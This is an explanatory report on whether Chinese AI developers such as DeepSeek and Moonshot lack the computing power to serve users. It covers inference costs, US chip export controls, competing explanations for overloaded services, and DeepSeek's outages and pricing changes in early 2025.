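# Are Chinese AI developers short of computing power to serve their users?

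## What serving a model takes and how a shortage shows

Since 2024, Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have repeatedly limited how much people can use them. Some temporarily stopped accepting payments, some capped the number of subscriptions on sale, and others slowed their services or cut back what free users get. They often blamed a lack of computing power. US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, may well be the cause of the shortage, but an overloaded service is weak evidence of that.

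The companies vary widely in size. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models' files for anyone to run. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, another Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models. The rest are internet groups with cloud businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.

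### From prompt to answer

Serving a model, also called inference, means running it after training to answer users' requests. The service first splits a request into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Its chips then process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produce the first token of the answer. As they work, they store intermediate results for every token in a part of memory called the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. They then generate the rest of the answer one token at a time.

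*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the two phases strain a chip in different ways. Reading the prompt (prefill) keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. While writing the answer (decode), the chip spends most of its time waiting on memory, because for each new token it must fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) and the request's cache.

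Fetching the model's weights for one user at a time wastes an expensive chip, so operators process requests in batches, using each fetch to generate the next token for many users. *GAUSS* (2026), a paper on simulating such systems, describes how throughput, the number of tokens per second across all users, rises with batch size until the arithmetic units are fully used. Memory can run out first, since every request in the batch needs its own cache. Bigger batches also make each user wait longer for each token, so the number of users a machine can serve depends on how slow an answer the operator is willing to give them.

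### Why some users cost far more than others

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the computing power.

Use is heavier in long conversations, where the model has to take account of the whole earlier exchange with each new message, and with reasoning models, which write out pages of working before they answer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that a commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. It found that the time to complete a request grew in proportion to the length of the output, while the length of the prompt barely affected it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accordingly took longest of the three models singled out. MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily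 for coding, by contrast had very long inputs and short outputs.

Coding agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself in many rounds, use an extreme number of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on 500 real software problems. The average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Most of these were input tokens, because the agent feeds the whole history back to the model in every round.

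That figure overstates the computing needed, probably by a lot. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains that a service processes only the newly added tokens if it still holds the cache for the earlier rounds. *RTP-LLM* (2026), an account of Alibaba's serving software, reports that up to 80–90% of the input in three of the company's services came from the cache. Caching saves computing only in the reading phase; the stored history still takes up memory, and the chip still accesses it for each new token. The multiplier also varies with the job. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 5,600 tokens per case when called directly, but two to five times as many inside coding agents (12,500 in Codex and 28,100 in Claude Code). Multiplying a company's user numbers by 1,200 is therefore unreliable, but a developer whose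 customers move from chatting to coding agents will still need many more machines per customer.

### A fixed number of chips and a load that moves

Requests also cluster at certain times of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests on to many model providers. Traffic was lowest between six and eight in the morning, Beijing time, peaked between three and four in the afternoon, and levelled off again in the evening.

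A hypothetical company has ten nodes, each a server with eight AI chips. Each node can work on 100 requests at once at a speed users find acceptable, and each request takes a minute, so the company can finish 1,000 requests a minute. At seven in the morning, 300 requests arrive a minute and seven nodes sit idle. Arrivals reach 900 a minute by noon and 1,300 by three o'clock, when the company is 300 a minute short, even though it has plenty of capacity over the day as a whole. Thirteen nodes would cover the peak, but ten of them would sit idle at seven in the morning. Real operators face the same waste. Lim (2026), writing for LG's AI research arm, gives an example in which 52 chips on average sit idle for about 12 hours a day.

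When demand exceeds capacity, a company can refuse the extra requests. DeepSeek does a version of this for each customer. Its documentation page *Rate Limit* (2026) allows each account 500 simultaneous requests to the V4 Pro model and returns an error for any beyond that. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Moonshot built to serve Kimi. If that system refuses a request only after reading the prompt, because no machine has room to write the answer, the computation spent on reading is wasted. In a test that replayed 23,000 real requests at double speed, forecasting the load and refusing early cut the number of refusals from 4,183 to 3,589.

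The company can also let people wait. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it said in its documentation that it set no limit on requests and warned of delays under heavy traffic (quoted in Willison, 2025). A queue is fine for a short peak, but in the example, 300 surplus requests a minute create a queue of 18,000 after an hour, and anyone who joins it then waits 18 minutes.

A shortage is less visible when the provider batches more requests together. Suppose each node takes 200 requests at once instead of 100, and each request now needs a minute and a half. The ten nodes then finish about 1,330 requests a minute, and everyone gets an answer, but slowly. This works only if memory has room for twice as many caches, which is one reason to limit the length of users' inputs. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that DeepSeek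 was doing both in mid-2025. Users waited many seconds for the first token, and the model could hold only 64,000 tokens of text at a time, one of the smallest limits of any major provider.

Other measures reduce demand. Closing subscriptions to new customers keeps a shortage from getting worse but doesn't relieve it immediately, because existing customers keep using what they have paid for. Suspending top-ups, the prepayments for the API (the paid interface through which other companies' software calls a model), reduces use only as customers run through their balances. A higher price reduces the number of requests, and a price that is higher only at the peak shifts some of them to the night. Heim told Scientific American that prices will eventually resolve the problem, but that companies for now prefer to ration use through quotas and similar means so that everybody gets some access. Companies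 that sell flat monthly subscriptions have little choice, because someone who uses the service ten times as much costs them roughly ten times as much and pays the same fee.

A company can also serve users with chips it normally uses for other work. If the invented company keeps twenty more nodes for training and experiments, it could borrow three every afternoon and return them in the evening. DeepSeek said in early 2025, in a text that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, that all its nodes served users at peak hours and some went back to research and training at night. Runway's *Borrowing the Night* describes a similar daily exchange at an American AI company. Borrowing nodes slows research, so managers may not want to do it. Heim cites reports that something like 60% of AI companies' computing goes to research and development, so the reserve can be large.

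### Too little capacity or too few chips

A capacity shortage means that a service has too few machines running to handle the requests it receives at its current price and speed. A chip shortage means that the company cannot buy or rent additional suitable chips at a workable price.

The invented company has a capacity shortage at three o'clock, but its customers cannot tell whether it is short of chips, because they would see the same error message in each of four cases. Its managers may be unwilling to use the research nodes to serve customers. The nodes they ordered in spring may be sitting in crates while the data centre waits for a power connection. The company may be able to rent three nodes tomorrow but have worked out that subscriptions would not cover the rent for a few busy hours a day. Or it may have offered every supplier double the going price and got nothing. The company is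 short of chips only in the last case.

An error message may not mean that a provider is short of capacity. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI uses one error code when a customer's request rate has risen too quickly and another when a model is temporarily overloaded. A screenshot of a failed request seldom shows which of the two happened.

Software also affects how many requests a set of chips can handle. When Moonshot's engineers replayed real Kimi traffic on 20 nodes, their system handled about 75% more requests at acceptable speed than 20 nodes running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The test used a stand-in model, and Kimi's prompts were unusually long, so the gain may not carry over elsewhere. Still, a company can run out of capacity with chips that would be enough for a rival with better software.

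The absence of overloaded servers doesn't show that a developer can get enough chips, either. The developer may have released a smaller model, kept its price high, or published the weights and left the serving to others. Zhou and his co-authors call DeepSeek's slow service an active decision to keep as many chips as possible for research, but in the same passage they also write that export controls have limited China's ability to serve models at all.

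What companies say or reveal about buying and renting chips is better evidence of a chip shortage. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when Kimi missed its speed targets, Moonshot could add machines or reject requests, but that adding machines was typically not feasible because the supply of chips was so uncertain. A Chinese developer was therefore reporting a shortage of both capacity to serve users and chips to expand it. They describe limited supply as a problem for many providers and do not attribute it to American rules in that passage, so the cause remains open.

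### The export controls up to 2025

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces those rules from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips of the American company Nvidia. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and which Chinese firms could buy for about a year. Rules issued in October 2023 restricted those chips too, and Nvidia brought out the H20, a modified H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which makes it better suited to generating answers than to training. According to NVIDIA (2025), the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 also needed a licence. The US government approved sales again that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds, and Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the chip.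 Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to sell the stronger H200 with a presumption of refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the change to judging applications case by case. Throughout, Chinese companies could still use chips in other firms' data centres and keep the chips they already had. DeepSeek, for example, was still serving its models on H800s in early 2025.

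## Four explanations and what each predicts

Analysts and the companies explain the overloaded services in four main ways. Many blame export controls for leaving Chinese developers with too few good chips. Others point out that any company runs short when its users multiply within days, and that AI chips are scarce everywhere. Some of the trouble may come from engineering: attacks, inexperienced operators, very large models, or poor software for Chinese chips. Some companies may also run short because they prefer to use their chips for research, or because they charge users too little to pay for more. Most of the public debate has been about whether export controls stop China from training strong models, so readers often have to infer what it implies for serving users.

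### Export controls

Zhou and colleagues put the case most directly, writing in July 2025 that the controls had hindered China's ability to serve useful models more than its ability to train them. As evidence that training had held up, they pointed to recent models from Tencent, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the social media company Rednote.

A chip shortage could well hurt serving more than training, because a training run is a fixed amount of work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s. Running 2,000 of those chips would finish the job in 58 days and running 1,000 would take 116, so a developer with half the chips gets the same model two months later. Serving takes chips every hour for as long as people use the model, and twice as many users need roughly twice as many chips. A service with half the chips it needs at a busy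 hour can't meet that demand by running them for longer.

The chip-hours come from *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's written testimony to a House science subcommittee in April 2025. Allen, who works on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that developing and serving good AI models both still require huge numbers of advanced chips. He was answering people who had concluded otherwise from the low cost of that run, about $5.6 million. He said the figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and all the computing for serving users. He did not argue that serving suffers more than training. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS commentary from early 2025, came closer to saying so when it noted that China still faced stubborn bottlenecks in scaling and deploying inference.

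Chinese companies were making the same complaint before DeepSeek became famous. In November 2023, Alibaba dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business and blamed the controls, which it said might "materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. Fortune (2024) reported this and also reported that Chinese firms were working through stockpiles of chips. Alibaba did have a motive to blame a foreign government, since it had just disappointed its investors.

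Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress a broader explanation in April 2026. He said Chinese start-ups had less computing power than their American competitors because of export controls, because Chinese chips were weaker and harder to get, and because the start-ups had far less capital. The controls also affect the supply of Chinese chips, because they cover chipmaking equipment. But a lack of capital would leave a small company short of computing power even if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

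Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, sees Chinese companies' publishing of their models as partly a sign of the shortage. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, he was surprised that Beijing allows such powerful models to become public. He attributed three quarters of Beijing's tolerance to officials who don't see the danger and the rest to a lack of computing power for inference. On that view, the publishing of weights would be partly an accidental result of the controls. The Decoder notes that OpenAI sells closed models and loses business to free ones.

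A good objection to the claim that serving suffers more than training is that the early controls limited the features that matter most in training, a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. They still allowed sales of the H20, which suits serving better than training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* therefore argued that the industry's shift towards inference was strengthening China's position. *DeepSeek Debates*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that the H20 made DeepSeek's serving more efficient, as it has more and faster memory than the H100.

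Zhou's claim, though, is about the number of chips, not their type. A company can own chips that are excellent for serving and still have too few. The objection also lost some force when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

Training has become more like serving because developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training rewards the good ones. This takes a lot of inference. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had used considerable computing power on this for R1 and had deliberately left the figure out of its paper. I would still expect a shortage to hurt serving first, but the gap between serving and training is probably smaller than the arithmetic for V3 suggests.

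### Doubts that the controls bind

Export controls bind if they leave companies with fewer or worse chips than they would otherwise use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known person to doubt that they do. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the kind and amount of computing behind Mythos, a leading Anthropic model, was "abundantly available in China". He argued that China makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, has plenty of memory, and could simply connect four or ten times as many older chips. Noahpinion's *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* reproduces these remarks, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure when pressed* gives Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster as the example of this approach. A month later, Huang told Fox Business that China had "all the chips they need", according to *Nvidia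 CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026).

Huang was not explaining why any chatbot was overloaded. If he is right, though, the cause has to be demand, engineering or company choices.

Huang's argument is about training a strong model, which a company does once, and about China as a whole. Serving adds a cost with every answer, and ten old chips doing the work of one new one need more electricity and space. A chip in an Alibaba data centre helps Moonshot only if Alibaba rents it out at a price Moonshot can afford. Nvidia also wants to sell to China, which gives Huang a reason to play down what the controls achieve. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he said that China, like every other power, wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. China could want those and still have enough less advanced chips, but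 the emphasis is different, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* pointed out the change that week.

A more practical doubt is that the controls leak. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in July 2026 that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China, which made part of the restrictions pointless. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China anyway. These leaks are serious, but they don't show that a start-up could easily get a thousand chips at short notice, and smuggled chips presumably cost more. Renting abroad has since become harder. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a US rule of 19 November 2026 closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centres.

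Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes other doubters, who argue that DeepSeek matched a leading American model with a fraction of the computing, so a company doesn't need masses of the best hardware to compete. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told the same House subcommittee as Allen that "traditional containment strategies won't work", according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025).

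In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim says that one model about as good as OpenAI's does not show that export controls have failed. Allen made a related point at the hearing covered in CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*. He said that Chinese industry should be compared with where it would be if US policy had been different. He also thought that the controls had done much less than they could have, because Washington was slow to stop sales of the H800.

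The argument from efficient training is even weaker when applied to serving. A good model attracts just as many users if it took little compute to train, and its owner needs chips to serve all of them.

### A rush of users in a worldwide shortage

Moonshot itself gave this explanation when it paused new subscriptions in July 2026. It said requests in the 48 hours after the launch of its Kimi K3 model had far exceeded its projections (TechNode, *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions*, 2026).

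This could happen to a developer in any country. Suppose the invented company with ten nodes releases a model so popular that its afternoon peak triples, from 1,300 requests a minute to 3,900. It now needs 39 nodes. Even if it stops all research and uses its twenty research nodes to serve users, it can handle only 3,000 requests a minute. It has to find nine more nodes within days, or 29 if it wants to continue its research.

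Its managers may also have good reason to wait. Users who arrive within a week can be gone a month later, and a company that has signed a three-year lease for 29 nodes must still pay for them. Zhou and colleagues found that visits to DeepSeek's website had fallen since the release of R1, while those to its main competitors had grown.

A company that does want more chips has to compete with buyers worldwide. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's own models had already created enough demand to affect H100 and H200 prices. Allen told Congress that Nvidia would have grown faster in recent years if TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, had had more production capacity. In *Jensen Huang*, the interviewer put Nvidia's purchase commitments for manufacturing, memory and packaging at almost $100 billion and asked whether the company had locked up scarce components for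 years ahead. Huang agreed that others would find such commitments hard to match. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Huang for claiming he can expand the whole supply chain with a few years' notice while repeatedly failing to expand it enough.

American companies are also short of computing power. Zhou and colleagues call Anthropic "compute constrained", like DeepSeek, although no export control stops Anthropic from buying chips. This is probably the best argument against blaming US policy for every slow Chinese service.

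Still, export controls can make a worldwide chip shortage worse for the buyers they restrict. Most buyers pay more or wait longer, but a buyer excluded by law may get no chips at any price. Chinese chip designers are in a similar position with TSMC, because Allen expected a January 2025 rule to make it nearly impossible for them to have advanced AI chips made there.

### Engineering limits

An attacker who floods a service with fake requests uses up its capacity just as real users do. DeepSeek blamed malicious attacks for some of its trouble in January 2025. If attacks were the only cause, better filtering would have solved the problem without new chips.

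Inexperience is another possible explanation. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in the same month and said that its daily traffic was much higher than that of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Most of the staff were there to do research, and the company mostly ran its own data centres, so some problems were likely.

Very large models are also hard to fit in a server's memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each, before counting any user's cache. The Decoder cites SemiAnalysis as saying that the model does not fit on a DGX B200, an Nvidia server with eight chips, and needs systems with 288 gigabytes of memory per chip. Eight chips of that size have about 2,300 gigabytes in total, which leaves about 900 for caches. Ball also found the model "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run.

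Moonshot chose to build K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a smaller model would have let it serve more people with the same machines. But the systems that suit K3 best are newer and more powerful than the H200, the chip for which the US relaxed its rules in January 2026. A company with plenty of those systems would have much less trouble serving a model of this size.

Allen said in 2025 that customers were making little use of the Huawei Ascend chips they had bought because they lacked compatible software. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and he expected a company like DeepSeek to need several years to move all its work from CUDA to CANN. A developer can therefore have many chips and still have too little usable capacity. It is partly subjective whether this counts as an engineering limit or an effect of export controls, since many of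 these customers would presumably have bought Nvidia chips if they could.

Poor engineering is not a very convincing explanation of the Chinese record in general, because several of these companies are unusually good at serving models efficiently. Patel and colleagues report that multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek introduced in 2024, shrinks the cache for each request by about 93.3%, so the same memory holds roughly fifteen times as many caches. Chan names two other ways Chinese developers save computing power: models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and a DeepSeek method that reduces the work of consulting earlier text. He regards both as responses to a shortage of computing power. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, says the same of Moonshot's Mooncake system. Engineering trouble more plausibly explains one bad week, or disappointing results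 on Huawei hardware, than recurring shortages.

### Research first, and low prices

Zhou and colleagues are also the main proponents of the view that DeepSeek chose to be short of computing power for serving users. In their account, the company wants to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and has little interest in making money from users or giving them a pleasant service. Because the models' weights are open, cloud companies with more chips can serve impatient customers, and DeepSeek's models still spread.

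Low prices could also contribute to a shortage. Patel and colleagues thought in January 2025 that DeepSeek was selling inference at cost to gain market share. A company that does this makes no profit from serving users that it could spend on machines, and each additional customer makes its service worse. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, observes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored the same on a combined set of tests. Luong was explaining the low prices and did not link them to shortages.

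How much a low price matters depends on whether a company can rent chips by the hour. Suppose the company with ten nodes is 300 requests a minute short for four hours every afternoon, or 72,000 requests. Three extra nodes have 24 chips, and at $2 per chip-hour, the rate in Allen's testimony, they cost $1,152 a day. If the company has to rent them around the clock, each additional request costs 1.6 cents. If it can rent them for just the four hours, each costs about 0.3 cents. A company that earns one cent per request would profit from renting by the hour but lose money renting by the day. If it could rent only by the day, it would go without the extra nodes, its customers would see a shortage, and its managers could truthfully tell them that it lacked computing power.

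Chinese companies also invest much less than American ones. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates for 2025 of at least $350 billion in capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though it clearly existed. The gap is hard to interpret, because companies may spend little if they don't expect customers to pay, if they can't raise the money, or if nobody is allowed to sell them the chips they want. Luong likewise leaves open whether China's whole approach to AI reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

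### How the explanations fit together

Zhou and colleagues can consistently hold both the export-control explanation and the priorities explanation. A company that can easily get more chips can satisfy both its researchers and its users. One that can't has to choose between them, and DeepSeek favored its researchers. On this reading, export controls forced DeepSeek to choose but didn't determine which group it favored.

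A harsher possibility is that DeepSeek would have given any additional chips to its researchers as well, if it cares as little about users as Zhou and colleagues say. Users would then have had the same slow service with or without export controls. The company's statements about its slow service are not enough to tell whether this is true, but knowing what it did when it got more chips would help.

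A rush of users and export controls can also both contribute to a shortage. The rush explains why a service ran out of capacity in a particular week, and the controls may explain why its owner could not add more the week after. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes the pause at Moonshot to surging demand and describes it as part of a general shortage under US restrictions. Moonshot said it was adding capacity as fast as it could, so it evidently had some way of getting more.

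Some of the explanations conflict. The claim that Chinese developers have all the chips they need contradicts the claim that controls keep them from serving their users. And if an attack alone caused an outage, that outage is not evidence about chips.

### Telling them apart

A service with too few machines fails at the daily peak, whether the shortage comes from export controls or from low prices. Failures in the middle of the afternoon therefore don't show which of the two is responsible. They do help to rule out attacks and faults, because neither is especially likely to happen during office hours.

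Comparisons with American companies are more informative. Anthropic's troubles show that a company can run short of computing power without export controls, but controls might still make Chinese companies run short sooner, stay short for longer, or cut off users at a much lower level of demand. A fair comparison would look at companies whose use grew at a similar rate.

Changes in the US rules provide another test. A popular new model strains the company that released it, whereas a binding rule should affect many Chinese developers at about the same time, after a delay while they use up their stocks of chips. The US changed licensing for the H20 in April 2025 and for the H200 in January 2026, and the rule on overseas rental followed that November. Eight days after that last change, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cited experts who said that tighter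 restrictions were curbing access to chips in the short term. It is too early to see much effect on the services themselves. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would raise the ratio of computing installed in the United States to computing available to Chinese firms from six to twelve in 2027. If rationing in China does not get worse under such a policy, that would be strong evidence against the export-control explanation.

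The four explanations differ most in what they predict after new chips arrive, so that may be the best time to test them. The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation if it were the main cause.

| | Export controls | Rush of users and worldwide shortage | Engineering limits | Company priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do shortages last? | Months or years, at many Chinese companies at once | Days or weeks after a launch; longer while chips are scarce everywhere | Hours or days for an attack or fault; months or more for software on unfamiliar chips | Until the company changes its prices or gives users more of its chips |
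| Does money end them? | Only in part: it buys weaker, smuggled or rented chips at a premium | Yes, at a higher price and often after a wait | Slowly, by paying for engineers and better software | Yes, if the company raises prices or decides to spend more on serving |
| Do they follow the time of day? | Yes | Yes, with a jump after a popular launch | No for attacks and faults; yes where poor software lowers capacity | Yes, unless the company lends research chips to users at the peak |
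| Do American firms have them too? | Yes, but milder and shorter for similar growth in use | Yes, and about as badly for similar growth in use | Yes, except for trouble with Chinese chips | Only firms that also put research first or charge too little |
| What happens when new chips arrive? | Limits ease soon afterwards | Limits ease until demand catches up | Little, until the software works well on them | Researchers get most of them and users notice little |

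## DeepSeek's outages and suspended top-ups in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released its reasoning model R1 with open weights and a licence that let anyone sell it. The company charged API customers $2.19 per million output tokens and offered the model free in its chatbot. Its first long outage came a week after the release. It stopped taking new payments for the API on 6 February and resumed on 25 February.

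### A month of trouble

The chatbot's app was nine days old and had few downloads when R1 came out. The data firm QuestMobile counted about 285,000 in the week to 19 January, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. Appfigures estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) that the total had just passed a million by Friday 24 January. It was 2.6 million by Monday morning, according to Economy Middle East (2025), and that day the app became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. QuestMobile counted 110 million downloads by 9 February and up to 97 million users in a single week.

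TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025) reports 22 million daily users on 31 January. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* gives almost the same number as the daily average for the whole month. That average can hardly be right, because the app had a million downloads on the 24th.

DeepSeek's status notices show when the service failed. The table combines notices from the company's own page with copies from IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025) and other entries on that monitoring site. Times are converted to Beijing time.

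| When | What went wrong | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January, afternoon | Website and API down | 27 minutes | IsDown |
| 26 January, about 23:00 | Website and API down | 41 minutes | IsDown |
| 27 January, 10:55 to 14:21 | API down | About three and a half hours | IsDown |
| 27 January, until 16:43 | Website and API down | About two hours | IsDown |
| 27 January, until 21:32 | Users unable to log in or sign up | About an hour | IsDown |
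| 27 January, 21:33, to 8 February, 14:49 | Degraded performance | 11 days 17 hours | DeepSeek (2025) |
| 8 February, 14:52, to 26 February, 10:02 | Degraded performance | 17 days 19 hours | IsDown |

Reuters (2025) called the outages of Monday 27 January DeepSeek's longest in around 90 days. DeepSeek opened the first of the two long notices a minute after the login trouble ended, and the second three minutes after closing the first, so it acknowledged problems almost continuously for 29 and a half days. But a degraded service still works some of the time, and DeepSeek did not publish how many requests failed.

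At 00:19 on 28 January, DeepSeek announced that it was limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", and that existing users could log in as usual. For a while only people with Chinese phone numbers could sign up, according to *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Its reporter found only a maintenance notice on the API platform on the morning of 29 January. Sign-ups seemed to be open again by 6 February, according to Landi's *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* (2025).

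That same day DeepSeek suspended API top-ups. It blamed "current server resource constraints" and said the suspension was "to prevent any potential impact on your operations", as translated in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. Customers could still spend their existing credit. When DeepSeek reopened top-ups 19 days later, a representative warned customers in a WeChat group that server resources would remain constrained during the day, according to The Japan Times.

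### Why refuse money

A company that sells prepaid credit for more requests than it can handle may fail to deliver service that customers have already paid for. The failures affect customers who paid earlier as much as those who paid most recently.

Suppose that customers of the invented company with ten nodes, which can finish 1,000 requests a minute, already send 950 a minute at the busiest hour. New top-ups would add 200, leaving the company 150 requests short every minute, or 13% of the total. The company has no reason to expect the failures to affect only new customers, so a business that built the model into its own product in January would see roughly one call in eight fail or be delayed. If the company refused the new top-ups, it could keep serving that business as before.

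One of DeepSeek's customers, Yizhuang Holdings, relied on the API to promote the chatbot's use in drug research, car manufacturing and other fields (Ning, 2025, *DeepSeek Halts API Service*).

The suspension protected existing customers unevenly, because they couldn't top up either. Those with large balances had a less crowded service until their credit ran out, while those who had paid in small amounts soon lost access. Nobody outside the company knows how quickly customers used up their credit and the load fell.

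Oddly, DeepSeek turned away paying customers while keeping its free chatbot running. Ning notes that its website and app contained no advertisements or paid items, so the chatbot earned nothing from its millions of users. A company trying to make as much money as possible from scarce machines would have cut back the chatbot and kept selling to businesses. DeepSeek did limit chatbot registrations for about a week, and Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* reports that users still often saw a message saying the servers were too busy. But turning away paying customers fits Zhou and colleagues' description of a company with little interest in revenue.

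### Two price changes

DeepSeek raised the API price of V3, its ordinary chat model, just after it suspended top-ups. From 9 February, the price per million tokens rose from 2 to 8 yuan ($1.09) for output, from 1 to 2 yuan for uncached input, and from 0.1 to 0.5 yuan for cached input (TechNode, 2025).

DeepSeek (2024) announced the date and dollar amounts of V3's price increase on 26 December, when it released the model and about two weeks before it launched the app, so Silicon UK is wrong to attribute the increase to the surge in demand. The increase presumably discouraged some use of V3 at a time when that helped DeepSeek. It may also have added to demand in the first week of February, since anyone with a large job for V3 had a reason to run it before the price of output quadrupled. R1, the model that had attracted the new users, still cost the same as at its launch.

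The second change was a night-time discount in response to the shortage. From 26 February, DeepSeek cut its prices between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time by half for V3 and by three quarters for R1 to reduce spikes in demand, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). A billion output tokens from R1 cost $2,190 by day and about $550 at night. The two models cost practically the same at night because the discount was larger for R1, which writes longer answers.

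DeepSeek said it wanted users to take advantage of the idle hours, as TMTPost's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025) reports. In California, those hours ran from 8:30 a.m. to 4:30 p.m., so American customers could get the discount during their normal working day. If they had used the service as heavily as Chinese customers did, the machines would not have been idle then. Chinese users therefore probably accounted for most of the daily peak, even though the app had topped the download charts in more than 140 markets.

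DeepSeek cut its prices at night instead of raising them during the day, so it evidently preferred to accept daytime congestion rather than charge more. Its pricing therefore caused some of the daytime shortage that remained after it reopened top-ups, regardless of why it had no more machines.

### How much the attacks explain

Two Chinese security firms reported attacks on DeepSeek. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) lists three waves of attacks on the API, on 25, 26 and 27 January, which lasted 35 minutes on average, and two on the chatbot, on 20 and 25 January, which averaged more than an hour. After DeepSeek moved its services to a new internet address on 28 January, the attackers targeted the new address within hours.

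NSFOCUS mainly saw reflection attacks. The attacker sends small queries to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so that the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. These replies clog the victim's network connection but never reach its AI chips, so a company under such an attack can be unreachable while its chips are mostly idle.

The attack times don't match the outages well. On 27 January, NSFOCUS detected an attack on the API at 18:09, nearly four hours after the long API outage had ended. On 26 January, the attack came at 13:12 and the outage at about 23:00. All the attack waves that NSFOCUS dates to before the long period of degraded service fall outside the outages in the table.

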